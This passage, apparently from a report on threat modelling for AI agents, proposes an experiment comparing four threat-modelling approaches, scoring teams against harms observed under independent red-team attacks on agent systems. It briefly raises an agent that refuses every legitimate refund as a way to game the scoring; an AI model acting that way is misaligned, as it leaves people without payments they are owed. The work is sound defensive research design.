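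Agreement between analysts is the easiest measure to obtain, but it measures reliability more than completeness. In one of the industrial case studies of STRIDE in *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), one team identified eight high-priority threats and the other identified four of the same eight. Capture-recapture estimates the total as (4 × 8) ÷ 4 = 8, which implies that the two teams together had found every high-priority threat. That is hard to believe with numbers this small. Agreement is still worth measuring because low agreement means that the result depends on who did the work.

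### A fair comparison of the four starting points

None of this research shows whether capability-first, design-first, attacker-first or harm-first modelling finds the most threats to an AI agent. An experiment could show this if it avoided the weaknesses of the earlier experiments.

The researchers would build perhaps six working systems, one of which could be the bank's two agents. They would randomly assign professional teams to the four starting points and give each team the same documents, time and amount of training. A fifth group would only brainstorm, to show whether any of the four starting points is worth the effort.

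If attacker-first teams had a published catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS and harm-first teams had none, the experiment would mostly test the catalogue. Half of the teams in each group should therefore use the best available catalogue for their approach, and the other half should work without one.

The most important choice is what to score the lists against. Any list drawn up by experts would favour the approach those experts prefer, so the researchers should run the systems after the teams have handed in their work, with thousands of ordinary cases, long sequences that let habits develop, and attacks by an independent red team. The harmful behaviours that occur would form the reference list. If a team had predicted a behaviour not on that list, the researchers would try to make it happen and give credit if they succeeded. That would remove the rule under which a student could lose marks for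 an original idea.

Two scorers who don't know which method a team used would decide whether each entry is specific enough for someone to choose and test a control. They would count wrong entries as well as correct ones, so that a team could not win by listing everything. The results should separate attacks, harmful choices by a single agent, and effects between agents, since one overall figure could hide the fact that a method finds nearly every attack and nothing else.

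The experiment would need about 125 teams, 25 in each of the five groups. In the publishing study, recall had a standard deviation of 0.25 between teams. With that much variation, about 25 teams per method would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two methods. Fewer teams would be needed if each analysed two systems with different methods, but the teams would carry ideas from the first analysis into the second.

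The researchers could also compare the controls that each team chooses based on its list. They would install each team's controls, rerun the same cases, and record the money lost, the records leaked and the legitimate claims left unpaid. A harm-first team with only eight entries could do well if one of them led to a cap on total refunds per claim. Counting unpaid legitimate claims would keep a team from scoring well with an agent that refuses every refund.
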